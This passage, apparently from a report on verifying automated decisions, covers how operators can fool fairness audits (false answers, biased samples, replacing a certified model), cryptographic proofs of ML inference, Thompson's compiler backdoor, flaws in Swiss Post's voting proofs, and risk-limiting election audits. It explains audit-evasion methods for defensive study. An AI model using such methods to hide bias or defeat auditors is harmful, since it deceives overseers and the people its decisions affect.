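| Language, hate-speech data | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate-speech result is poor because the smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts, so very few false answers were enough to hide the gap.

These gains depend on how the operator reacts. In all seven comparisons, the number of false answers is about enough to erase the whole gap in the hidden audit but only half of it in the ordinary audit, and this difference accounts for most of the improvement. An operator willing to risk failing could change fewer answers. Godinot and colleagues call their formula for the hidden audit a lower bound, but their proof gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, which may be more than the minimum.

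The operator also still sees the candidate set, so it could answer all 2,000 queries from a specially prepared model. Only the canaries in the protocol would connect those answers to what real claimants receive.

An operator that chooses which records an auditor sees may be able to hide its system's behaviour without falsifying any answers. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study an operator that sends the auditor a misleading sample of its data. In one of their methods, the operator finds the smallest reweighting of its records that raises the ratio between two groups' approval rates to a required level, often 0.8, and draws the sample from the reweighted data. Statistical tests can compare the sample with the original data, but in this set-up only a supervisory authority, not the auditor, has the full dataset needed to run them.

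### Replacing the model after the audit

Even if every answer is honest, the operator can change its model once the audit is over. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this could do if the new model must give the same decisions as the old one on every record that the auditor checked. A company can widen the gap between two groups by approving more people in one group or refusing more in the other. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it could change in this way, B the number of audited records and s_max the size of the larger group. Whichever records the auditor picks, the company can widen the gap by at least

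(N − B)/s_max.

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for loans, and the certified model approves half of each group. The company could later approve the 2,500 men it had refused and refuse the 2,500 women it had approved, so N is 5,000. If the auditor has checked 500 records, she can block at most 500 of these changes. The gap in approval rates could grow from zero to 4,500/5,000, or 0.9. For example, the company might approve 95% of the men and 5% of the women and still match the audit on every record she checked.

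This calculation favours the auditor because it assumes that she checks only refused men and approved women. She could not measure the true gap from such a sample. For that she needs a balanced sample, in which half of her checks go to people whose decisions the company does not want to change. Under Verma and colleagues' second formula, which covers balanced samples, the worst case is 0.95. By the same formulas, limiting the possible increase to 10 points among 10,000 applicants would take 4,500 checks if all of them fell on refused men and approved women, or 9,000 with a balanced sample.

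The bound assumes that the company's model can memorise without limit, so it can repeat the audited decisions exactly and give any answer to everyone else. Verma and colleagues justify this assumption by the ability of very large models to memorise arbitrary labels. A company might not even need a large model, because an operator can override the output for selected inputs without retraining, as Godinot and colleagues observe.

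A company that sticks to an ordinary model has less freedom to hide bias. Such a model tends to treat similar applicants alike, so fixing its decisions on some records also constrains its decisions on others. Verma and colleagues tested this with data on student performance, German credit and criminal reoffending. For each set of audited records, they searched for the most biased model that agreed with them. The gaps they found were consistently smaller than the theoretical bounds. With logistic regression on the reoffending data, about 50 audited records left very little room for hidden bias. Auditing records near the model's decision boundary, where small changes to the model flip the outcome, also helped, especially for neural networks.

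The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, but an auditor can rely on them only if she knows what type of model the company will use afterwards. She would be in a stronger position if the company had to commit to the certified model and prove that it used that model for its later decisions.

### What auditors know and whom they work for

Canaries work best when the auditor knows the deployed system's actual answers. Often she knows only the right answers, such as which past claims turned out to be overpaid. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this knowledge helps. It doesn't help at all if the operator has it too. The auditor must accept some range of answers as plausible, and that range must include at least one fair set of answers, or the audit would be pointless. An operator that knows the range can submit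 that fair set, so an auditor who relies on a public dataset is easy to fool.

With private data, the auditor can become suspicious when the answers contain more errors than a good model would make. But honest models also err on roughly 10% to 20% of cases in these experiments, and a dishonest operator can hide its changes among those errors. To simulate such an operator, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used four standard methods for making models fairer. These methods try to close a gap while changing as few answers as possible, which is also the best way to fake an audit.

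The experiments used photographs of celebrities and US census data on employment. The operator could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. In one of the four comparisons, where the model had to tell whether a person was smiling, the gap that the operator could hide shrank to zero as the auditor's private data grew from 100 examples to 5,000. Models recognise smiles so accurately that the auditor can set a strict threshold for errors. In the other three comparisons, some unfairness remained hidden however much data the auditor had. An auditor of a benefits score should probably expect the same, because overpayments are much harder to predict than smiles are to recognise.

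The auditor may also be dishonest. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) consider auditors, such as hospitals or employers, who each hold a small number of sensitive records. Each auditor queries the model with its own records and tells the others only how many people were in each group and how many of them received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions across all the records. But no auditor can check another's counts, so one who secretly works for the model's provider can invent them. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors examined a model with a true gap of 23 points. Two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the estimate below the 5-point limit.

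Biswas and colleagues' defence splits the audit into rounds, gives each auditor a fixed number of queries per round, and compares each auditor's new counts with their earlier ones. Honest auditors draw from the same pool of records each time, so their proportions stay fairly stable. A dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting his counts to cancel out the others' reports will look erratic, so the defence gives his counts less weight.

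The researchers tested this on a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. The unfair model passed 97% of the audits with no defence and 3% with the defence. Taking the median of the auditors' rates, a common way to limit the influence of outliers, let it pass 24%, partly because honest auditors with unusual records are outliers too. The hardest case was a true gap of 6 points, just over the limit, where 19 dishonest auditors still succeeded 20% of the time.

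The dishonest auditors in these tests all worked for the provider but did not coordinate. They also changed their reports from round to round, and the defence works by detecting such changes. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade detectors of this type, but argue that such an attacker would lose the ability to cancel the honest reports as they arrive. That may make the attack less precise, but an auditor who invented a set of people at the start and reported similar proportions in every round would get about as much weight as an honest one, and could keep pulling the estimate towards zero.

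## Cryptographic proofs and tamper-evident records

Much of the cheating described so far depends on timing. An operator passes an audit and then replaces the model, or rewrites a log after learning which entries matter. Cryptography can prevent this if designers plan for it from the start. Procedural regularity means applying one rule, fixed in advance, to every case. Kroll and colleagues work out how to guarantee it in the lottery through which the US State Department awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year.

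The Department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth, puts each region's applicants in random order and takes winners from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect it of favouring its friends, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they must have helped US agencies. The results it first announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing everything isn't a good way to settle the doubts, because many applicants don't want others to know that they applied. Outsiders couldn't rerun the draw either, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would get different ones each time.

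### A lottery that entrants can check

Under Kroll and colleagues' design, the Department first publishes a commitment to its software, well before the draw. A simple commitment has the form

c = H(m, r),

where m is the file, r is a long random number called the opening key, and H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The Department can't change the file later, because nobody can feasibly find a second file and key with the same fingerprint. The opening key keeps the contents secret. Without it, someone who suspected that a neighbour had applied could fill in the neighbour's details, hash them and look for a match.

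When the application period closes, the Department also commits to the applications. It can combine a million commitments into one with a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. To show an applicant that her application is included, the Department gives her the 20 hashes she needs to recompute the root from her own entry.

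The seed is a short random number from which the software computes all its other random numbers. Anyone with the seed and the inputs can repeat the draw exactly. If the Department chose the seed alone, it could keep trying new ones until a favoured applicant won. An applicant with one chance in twenty would have a 99% chance of winning at least once in 90 trial draws. (An insider at an American lottery association did rig its random numbers, as a later section describes.) Kroll and colleagues therefore propose combining several sources, such as a number to which the Department committed before applications opened, numbers from outside organisations or a public dice roll, and digits that applicants enter on their forms. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one contributor chose at random. The outside organisations should also commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one, or the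 last to choose could pick a number that gives the result it wants. The last to reveal its number could still work out the result first and refuse to reveal it, so the rules need a penalty for refusing.

The software then computes a number for each application from the seed and a hash of the application's contents, and sorts the applications in each region by these numbers. Finally, the Department gives each entrant a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications with the published seed, produced the announced result. The proof reveals nothing else. An operator could publish a meaningless number as its commitment and later claim to have lost the key, but it couldn't produce a valid proof from that number.

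| Step | Fraud that it blocks |
|---|---|
| Commit to the software before applications arrive | Writing the rule to suit a known applicant |
| Commit to the applications before the seed exists | Adding, dropping or editing applications after seeing the draw |
| Build the seed from several sources | Repeating the draw until a friend wins |
| Compute each number from the application's contents | Reordering the applications |
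| Prove the result | Announcing other winners, or using different software for some applicants |

### What a valid proof leaves open

As with any proof of faithful execution, the rule may still be bad, or the program may contain an undetectable backdoor. If the Department had committed to the faulty software of 2012, it could have proved that its results came from that software even though they were wrong, so somebody still has to compare the code with the law. Kroll and colleagues point out that an operator can prove some properties of the rule itself. For example, the software could make each decision twice, with the applicant's gender reversed the second time, and the operator could prove that the results always agree. But a rule could pass this test and still disadvantage women by penalising part-time work.

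The proof also does not show that the inputs are true. The Department could invent applications before the deadline and give any visas those applications won to people of its choice. If 5% of a region's applications were invented, the Department would control about 5% of that region's places. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out is technically difficult, and refer to research on secure voting for methods.

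A second process may also affect the outcome. Winners of the visa lottery still go through eligibility screening, where an official could deliberately exclude somebody. The benefits agency could prove that every recorded score came from the committed rule while an official opened investigations from a private list.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

A proof is of little use to an outsider if checking it takes as much work as the original computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many recent systems use to make checking take less work. The protocol suits neural networks because they mostly multiply matrices, and each entry of the product is a long sum.

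Suppose an operator claims that about a billion numbers add up to v. It treats them as the values that a polynomial g in 30 variables takes when each variable is zero or one. It first sends a polynomial in one variable, s₁(X), which should equal the sum of g over the other 29 variables. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = v, picks a random number r₁, and asks the operator to prove that g, with its first variable set to r₁, adds up to s₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable. After 30 rounds, the verifier needs only the value of g at one random point, which the operator supplies by opening its commitment to g at that point.

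An operator that lies about the total must send a wrong polynomial at some stage. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier chooses from p possible numbers, the lie survives a round with probability at most d/p. Over n rounds the chance of escape is at most

nd/p.

With 30 rounds, polynomials of degree two and p around 2¹²⁸, the chance that a false total passes is less than one in 10³⁶. Changing one of the billion numbers changes the total, so the protocol would almost certainly detect it. An auditor who rechecked a few of the numbers at random would be very unlikely to find the change.

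Some functions in a neural network, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums. For these, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. It can also mask its messages with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the model. To publish a proof that anyone can check later, the operator replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of the exchange so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform.

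### Proofs for machine learning

Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a company selling access to a language model can save money by secretly running a smaller one. In principle, a proof of inference rules this out by showing that the answer came from the model the company committed to.

Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of output from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older estimate counts a full pass through the model for every new token, while newer systems prove the whole text at once. Solberg puts the speedup over the older system at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token, some of which presumably comes from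 a newer processor.

Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Solberg's proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB, and not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and has handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. By default, though, each proof covers only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

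Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the order of the calculations, which makes exact proofs difficult. In one test, Solberg's integer version and the original model had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The operator therefore has to serve the integer version to its users, or the proof will be about text they never received.

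*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. An operator can discard a proof whose samples reveal bad work and try again, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Keeping the overall chance of successful cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ then takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the computation if σ is a half, and 691 from each if it is a tenth. At the default setting of a half, an operator could skip almost half of the work in every answer without being caught. The check would still expose a company that used a cheaper model for the whole answer, which is the kind of fraud Song has in mind.

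*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that opens only the activations along a path through the network. The paper reports that the operator can commit to its computation in 5.8 milliseconds and a client can check the opened path in 12.44 milliseconds. A full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The path method is faster, but each check leaves most of the computation unexamined.

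Proofs of fairness exist for smaller models. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), an operator commits to a classifier and a dataset, adjusts the classifier's thresholds to meet a fairness limit, and proves that it has done so. *FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual cases. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that a certificate that is valid for the audit data may not hold for new data unless the auditor's data is independent of the model.

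Training is much harder to prove, because the proof must cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

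Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the trainer commits first, it can't fit the model to the test. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights, so it wouldn't help the bank that wanted proof of honest training as protection against a backdoor. The reported times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic inputs, not measurements of complete audits.

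| What the operator proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of small language models | 124–270 million | 0.3–0.9 s per token | 1–3.7 s | Xia and colleagues |
| Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 19 s | Solberg |
| One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Score on 512 tokens of the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s | Liang and colleagues |

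The hardware and security settings differ, so only the large differences mean much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes systems for proving language-model output as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary serving. The output of a logistic regression like CNAF's is far easier to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that a laptop took 14 seconds to prove the output of a model with 250,000 parameters and about half a second to verify the proof. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent a benefits agency from proving its scores.

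### Trusted hardware

Some processors support remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software they are running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a program starts in a protected area, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it together with a fresh random number from the outsider. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program she inspected.

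Hardware attestation takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof because the program runs at close to normal speed. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Anyone who obtained a chip's key could sign a false attestation. The operator could also send auditors to an attested machine and everyone else to a different one, unless ordinary users check attestations too.

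AI companies are interested in this hardware for their own protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on using it to secure the company's model weights and its users' data. The same hardware could reassure a regulator, if the regulator can link the attested hash to code it has inspected.

### Linking the running program to its source code

Computers run a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code people inspect. Compiling the same source code twice often gives different binaries because compilers may insert the time, file locations or other details of the machine. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An outsider can then compile the inspected code, hash the resulting binary and compare that hash with the one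 in an attestation.

The link matters because operators do replace approved software. Kroll and colleagues note that voting systems in the United States have in many cases run uncertified updates in place of certified versions, because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

Even a reproducible build can't rule out a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described one in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The compiler detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password as a backdoor. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and adds both modifications to that version. The attacker can then delete the modifications from the source code, and they will survive in the binary. If everyone uses that compiler, their builds will match even though they all contain the backdoor.

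David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final binary will be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source code, so a mismatch needs investigation. A match is good evidence against tampering unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

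### Public logs

A commitment only helps if everyone sees the same one. Otherwise, an operator could give each person a different commitment, or replace an old one and deny that it existed. An append-only public log helps prevent this by storing entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishing a signed root. The log's operator can show that it has added entries without changing old ones by supplying a few hashes from which anyone can compute both the old root and the new one. The log's operator could still show different trees to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive.

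The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. A browser relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority to confirm that it has reached the genuine website. Browsers trust many such authorities, and any of them could mistakenly or dishonestly issue a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, so website owners can watch for ones they never requested.

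In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec explained that it was a test and listed other test certificates it had issued for outside organisations, but Google searched the certificate logs and found more that weren't on the list. The logs made the certificates visible to someone who knew which ones were genuine, but didn't prevent Symantec from issuing them.

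The certificate for google.com was in the logs because Google's Chrome browser required logging before it would give that class of certificate a special label. Browsers later began to reject ordinary certificates that lacked evidence of logging. This is one answer to the problem of a second, unrecorded process, because an unlogged certificate is of little use to its holder. A legislature could apply the same principle to benefits by giving an investigation no legal effect unless a public log already held commitments to the claimant's score and the version of the rule. An official could still open an investigation from a private list, but the agency couldn't lawfully act on that investigation.

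### Errors in the proofs themselves

In 2019, Swiss Post was preparing to introduce an online voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. The system's servers would shuffle the encrypted votes, so that nobody could connect a vote with a voter, and then decrypt them. Each server had to prove that it hadn't changed any votes. Swiss Post published the source code, and Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found that a dishonest server could alter votes and still produce proofs that passed every check.

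One flaw was in the commitments. In simplified form, they were numbers

c = gᵐhʳ,

calculated modulo a large prime, where m is the committed value, r is the opening key, and g and h are public numbers. This is secure only if nobody knows the exponent t for which h = gᵗ. Anyone who does can open the same commitment to a different value m′ by using the key

r′ = r + (m − m′)/t.

Scytl's voting software let a server generate the public numbers for its shuffle proof without showing that it had done so safely. A server that kept the secret value used to generate them could change votes during the shuffle and still produce a valid-looking proof that it had only reordered them. Generating the numbers with a public procedure that leaves nobody knowing this value removes the flaw.

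The researchers found a second flaw in the proof of decryption. The software used the Fiat–Shamir transform but left part of the statement out of the hash. A dishonest server could calculate the challenge first and then choose the missing part to fit it. It could then turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count and still produce a proof that it had decrypted them correctly.

Other researchers independently found some of the same problems. Another flaw affected an older version that several cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the national vote in May 2019.

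## Election audits and public counting

A paper ballot lets outsiders check a count without relying on any program or cryptographic proof, because software can't alter a vote recorded on paper. If someone disputes the result from a paperless voting machine, officials can test the machine, read its code or print the stored votes again, but none of this shows what the voters chose.

Rivest and Wack (2006) argue in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* that election authorities should use software-independent voting systems, in which an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. In a later paper of the same title, Rivest (2008) offers a thought experiment in which you can secretly replace every program in the voting system with one of your own. If you could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on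 its software.

Suppose voters mark paper ballots by hand and an optical scanner counts them. Malicious software could make the scanner report any totals, but a hand count of the paper would expose false ones. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The hand count can show that a particular result is right without anyone having to show that the scanner is free of bugs and backdoors, which Rivest considers effectively impossible.

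Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked ballots allow this because a hand count can replace the machine's totals. In parallel testing, officials try out some machines with known votes while the election is under way. Rivest doesn't accept this as a substitute because malicious code could work correctly until a voter signalled to it that the votes were real.

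Paper records can confirm a count only if someone checks them. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, updated in September 2026, all 50 US states now check their counts after elections, and 36 require a traditional audit. A traditional audit usually recounts a fixed share of the ballots or precincts, which may be far more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close race. Seven states require a risk-limiting audit, whose size depends on the margin.

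### The audit as an algorithm

A risk-limiting audit examines randomly chosen ballots until there is strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If that evidence doesn't appear, the audit becomes a full hand count. It has five steps:

1. Officials secure the paper and write a manifest, which lists how many ballots each box or batch contains.
2. They commit to the machine totals by publishing them, along with the machine's record of each batch or ballot if the audit will use it.
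3. They roll dice in public to get a seed, which a published program turns into a list of ballots.
4. People read those ballots and update a test statistic, which measures the evidence for the reported winner.
5. If the statistic passes a threshold, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more ballots, up to a full hand count that replaces the machine result.

The dice let outsiders check that nobody chose which ballots to audit. In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice, as WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports. Each die supplies one digit, so there are 10²⁰ possible seeds. Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012) explains how auditors use the manifest to match the program's numbers to ballots. If the first batch holds 230 ballots and the second 312, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch.

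Officials have to report the totals before anyone rolls the dice that determine the sample. Otherwise, an official could correct the records for the sampled ballots alone. It also matters who rolls the dice. Pennsylvania livestreamed its ceremony in 2026, but all ten people who took turns rolling were employees of the department running the audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes ceremonies in which observers roll the dice. Having observers roll is better for the same reason that the visa lottery's seed should have several contributors.

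### How many ballots it takes

Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of the ballots cast, and the risk limit is 5%. If the voting system records how it read each ballot, auditors can compare those records with the paper ballots. One misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, by giving the winner a vote that belongs to the loser. The machine must therefore have misread at least 1% of the ballots to name the wrong winner. By the rule of three, about 300 random comparisons without a mismatch would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Lindeman and Stark's formula increases the sample by about 4%, to about 310, so that one serious error doesn't automatically force a full hand count. For a 10% risk limit and the same 2% margin, they give a sample of 240 ballots, and the calculation here gives 239.

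That sample size assumes every comparison matches. Lindeman and Stark's rule adds 70 ballots to the sample at this margin for each ballot on which the machine inflated the lead by one vote. They expect a few of these errors because scanners misread faint or hesitant marks. A two-vote error adds 350 ballots but should be very rare.

Many voting systems can't supply a record for each ballot. For these systems, auditors can draw a random sample of paper ballots and check whether it supports the reported winner's lead. A test statistic, T, starts at 1. If the reported result is 51% to 49%, each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies T by 1.02 (twice 0.51), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.98 (twice 0.49). The audit stops when T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%.

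If the race was really a tie, the two factors average 1, so T doesn't grow on average. If the reported winner lost, T tends to shrink. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing.

If the reported result is right, the logarithm of T grows on average by

0.51 × ln(1.02) + 0.49 × ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002

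per ballot. It has to reach ln(20), which is about 3, so the audit needs about 15,000 ballots on average. Lindeman and Stark work through a winner with 52% of the vote and a 10% risk limit. They test against a share of 51%, to allow for small errors in the reported result, and expect to examine 3,860 ballots. The same method gives about 3,820.

| Margin | Ballots to compare with machine records | Ballots to poll, on average |
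|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 600 |
| 2% | 310 | 15,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,250 | 240,000 |

*These figures assume a 5% risk limit, two candidates and a correct reported result, with no errors found in the comparisons.*

Halving the margin of victory doubles the number of ballots a comparison audit must check and quadruples the number for a polling audit. The size of the electorate has little effect. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California at a 10% risk limit, although voters there cast 13.7 million.

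The average workload can mislead officials planning an audit, because an unlucky sample takes much longer. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how many ballots a state would have to draw for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. For Florida's 2016 presidential race, which had a margin of 1.24%, an established ballot polling method needs 96,608 draws, while the paper's new method needs 46,563.

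### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes misread it as the chance that the final result is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 contests are audited with a 5% risk limit, and the machines reported the wrong winner in ten of them. The audits would leave at most 0.5 wrong results uncorrected on average, or about one in every 2,000 contests. If the machines had reported the wrong winner in all 1,000, up to 50 wrong results would survive on average, and every result that passed without a full hand count would be wrong. The 5% limit applies however often the machines are wrong, but the chance that a certified winner really lost also depends on that error rate.

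### Use in American elections

An early trial took place in Merced County, California, in 2011. The county's machines couldn't report how they had read individual ballots, so a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of all 7,120 ballots. The four people present each supplied two digits of the seed used to choose ballots at random. They compared 198 paper ballots with the student's records and found no differences. His totals gave the same winners as the official count, so the audit confirmed that count too.

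Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2017, three years later than its law originally required. Most counties could compare individual ballots with machine records.

Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential race was much larger. Joe Biden led by about 12,000 votes out of five million, and at that margin a polling audit with a 5% risk limit would have needed close to a million ballots on average. Officials counted every ballot by hand instead. Good Morning America reported that no county's hand count differed from its machine count by more than 0.73%. The count confirmed Biden's win, but the state didn't replace the reported totals with the new ones. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* concludes that it is unclear whether audit results are binding there. If they aren't, Georgia's audits lack the algorithm's last step, which is to correct the reported result when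 the audit finds a different winner.

In 2026, Georgia's legislature extended the audits to many more contests. According to *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), from the local site Focal News, that November's audit covered 20 contests at a 5% risk limit. Auditors examined 1,050,204 ballots, about a quarter of those cast, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results. The sample was so large partly because they compared totals for 600 whole batches, averaging 1,750 ballots each. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 individual ballots as from 100 entire precincts.

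Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit the same month, covering a US Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

### Custody, and ballots that voters don't check

Risk-limiting audits assume that the paper ballots are complete and unaltered. If someone replaces ballots before the audit, the hand count will include the fraudulent ones. Lindeman and Stark say that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". They recommend a separate compliance audit, which checks whether officials followed the rules for protecting the paper. The ballot manifest needs checking too, because an audit can't draw a ballot from a box that isn't listed. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and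 Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out that compiling a manifest according to best practice means handling every ballot in the election.

Auditing early leaves less time for paper ballots to go missing. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) propose that poll workers start sampling on election night, before the ballots leave the polling place. Each ballot would have the same small chance of selection, so nobody would need a manifest, the inventory of how the ballots are stored. With a 1% sample and a 5% risk limit, this method would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states.

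Old ballots are harder to rely on. In January 2026 the FBI took hundreds of boxes of ballots and other records from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. The county tried to get them back but received only a digital copy, according to Scripps News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Anyone who recounts those ballots now has to trust the FBI's handling of them as well as the county's.

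Audits are also weaker when a machine marks the ballot. In Georgia, people who vote in person use a touchscreen that prints their choices as text and as a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. A hand count of the text would reveal a code that didn't match it. But if the machine printed the wrong name in both places and the voter didn't notice, every later count would repeat the error.

Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters would notice. In a mock election by University of Michigan researchers, machines changed one choice on every printout, and only about 7% of voters told a poll worker when nobody had prompted them to check. Machines would have to switch 10,000 votes to reverse a 2% margin among a million ballots, and at that reporting rate about 700 voters would complain. Officials would have reason to investigate, but they couldn't easily tell whether a machine had changed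 a vote or a voter had misremembered it, and they couldn't recover the choices of voters who hadn't complained.

Georgia's officials defend the ballot-printing machines by pointing to mistakes on hand-marked ballots. An audit of ballot images from November 2026 found 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots, only 14 of them on machine-printed ballots (CBS News, *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit*, 2026). This is good evidence that printed ballots are easy to count, but it doesn't show that they match what voters chose, because the audit starts from the printout. A better reply is to get more voters to check their printouts. In the Michigan experiment, voters caught far more errors when they carried a written list of their choices and a poll worker reminded them to compare it with the printout. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters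 mark themselves. Georgia plans to have a new voting system in place for 2028.

### Close races and distrust

Audits also become expensive when the margin is small. In November 2026 the race for Kansas secretary of state was decided by 5,600 of 1.119 million votes, or 0.5%. A polling audit at a 5% risk limit would have needed more than a fifth of all ballots on average. Comparing individual ballots with machine records would have required only about 1,250 ballots, so buying equipment that keeps those records is the better answer to the cost objection. KMUW's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reports that the state's own audits shifted fewer than 100 votes across three close statewide contests. The elections director attributed every discrepancy to voters marking their ballots oddly.

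A race for the Kansas House ended with a margin of 84 votes. When a margin is that small, there is little alternative to hand counting every ballot, so the accuracy of the hand count matters. But people also miscount. When Wyoming required its counties to hand count 5% of ballots in 2026, Campbell County found ten discrepancies and blamed all of them on the hand counters, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Idaho's Benewah County, which counts all its ballots by hand, reported 2,170 ballots in six precincts in November, but a state audit team could find only 2,134, according to *How should we count our ballots?* in the newsletter Gem State Chronicle.

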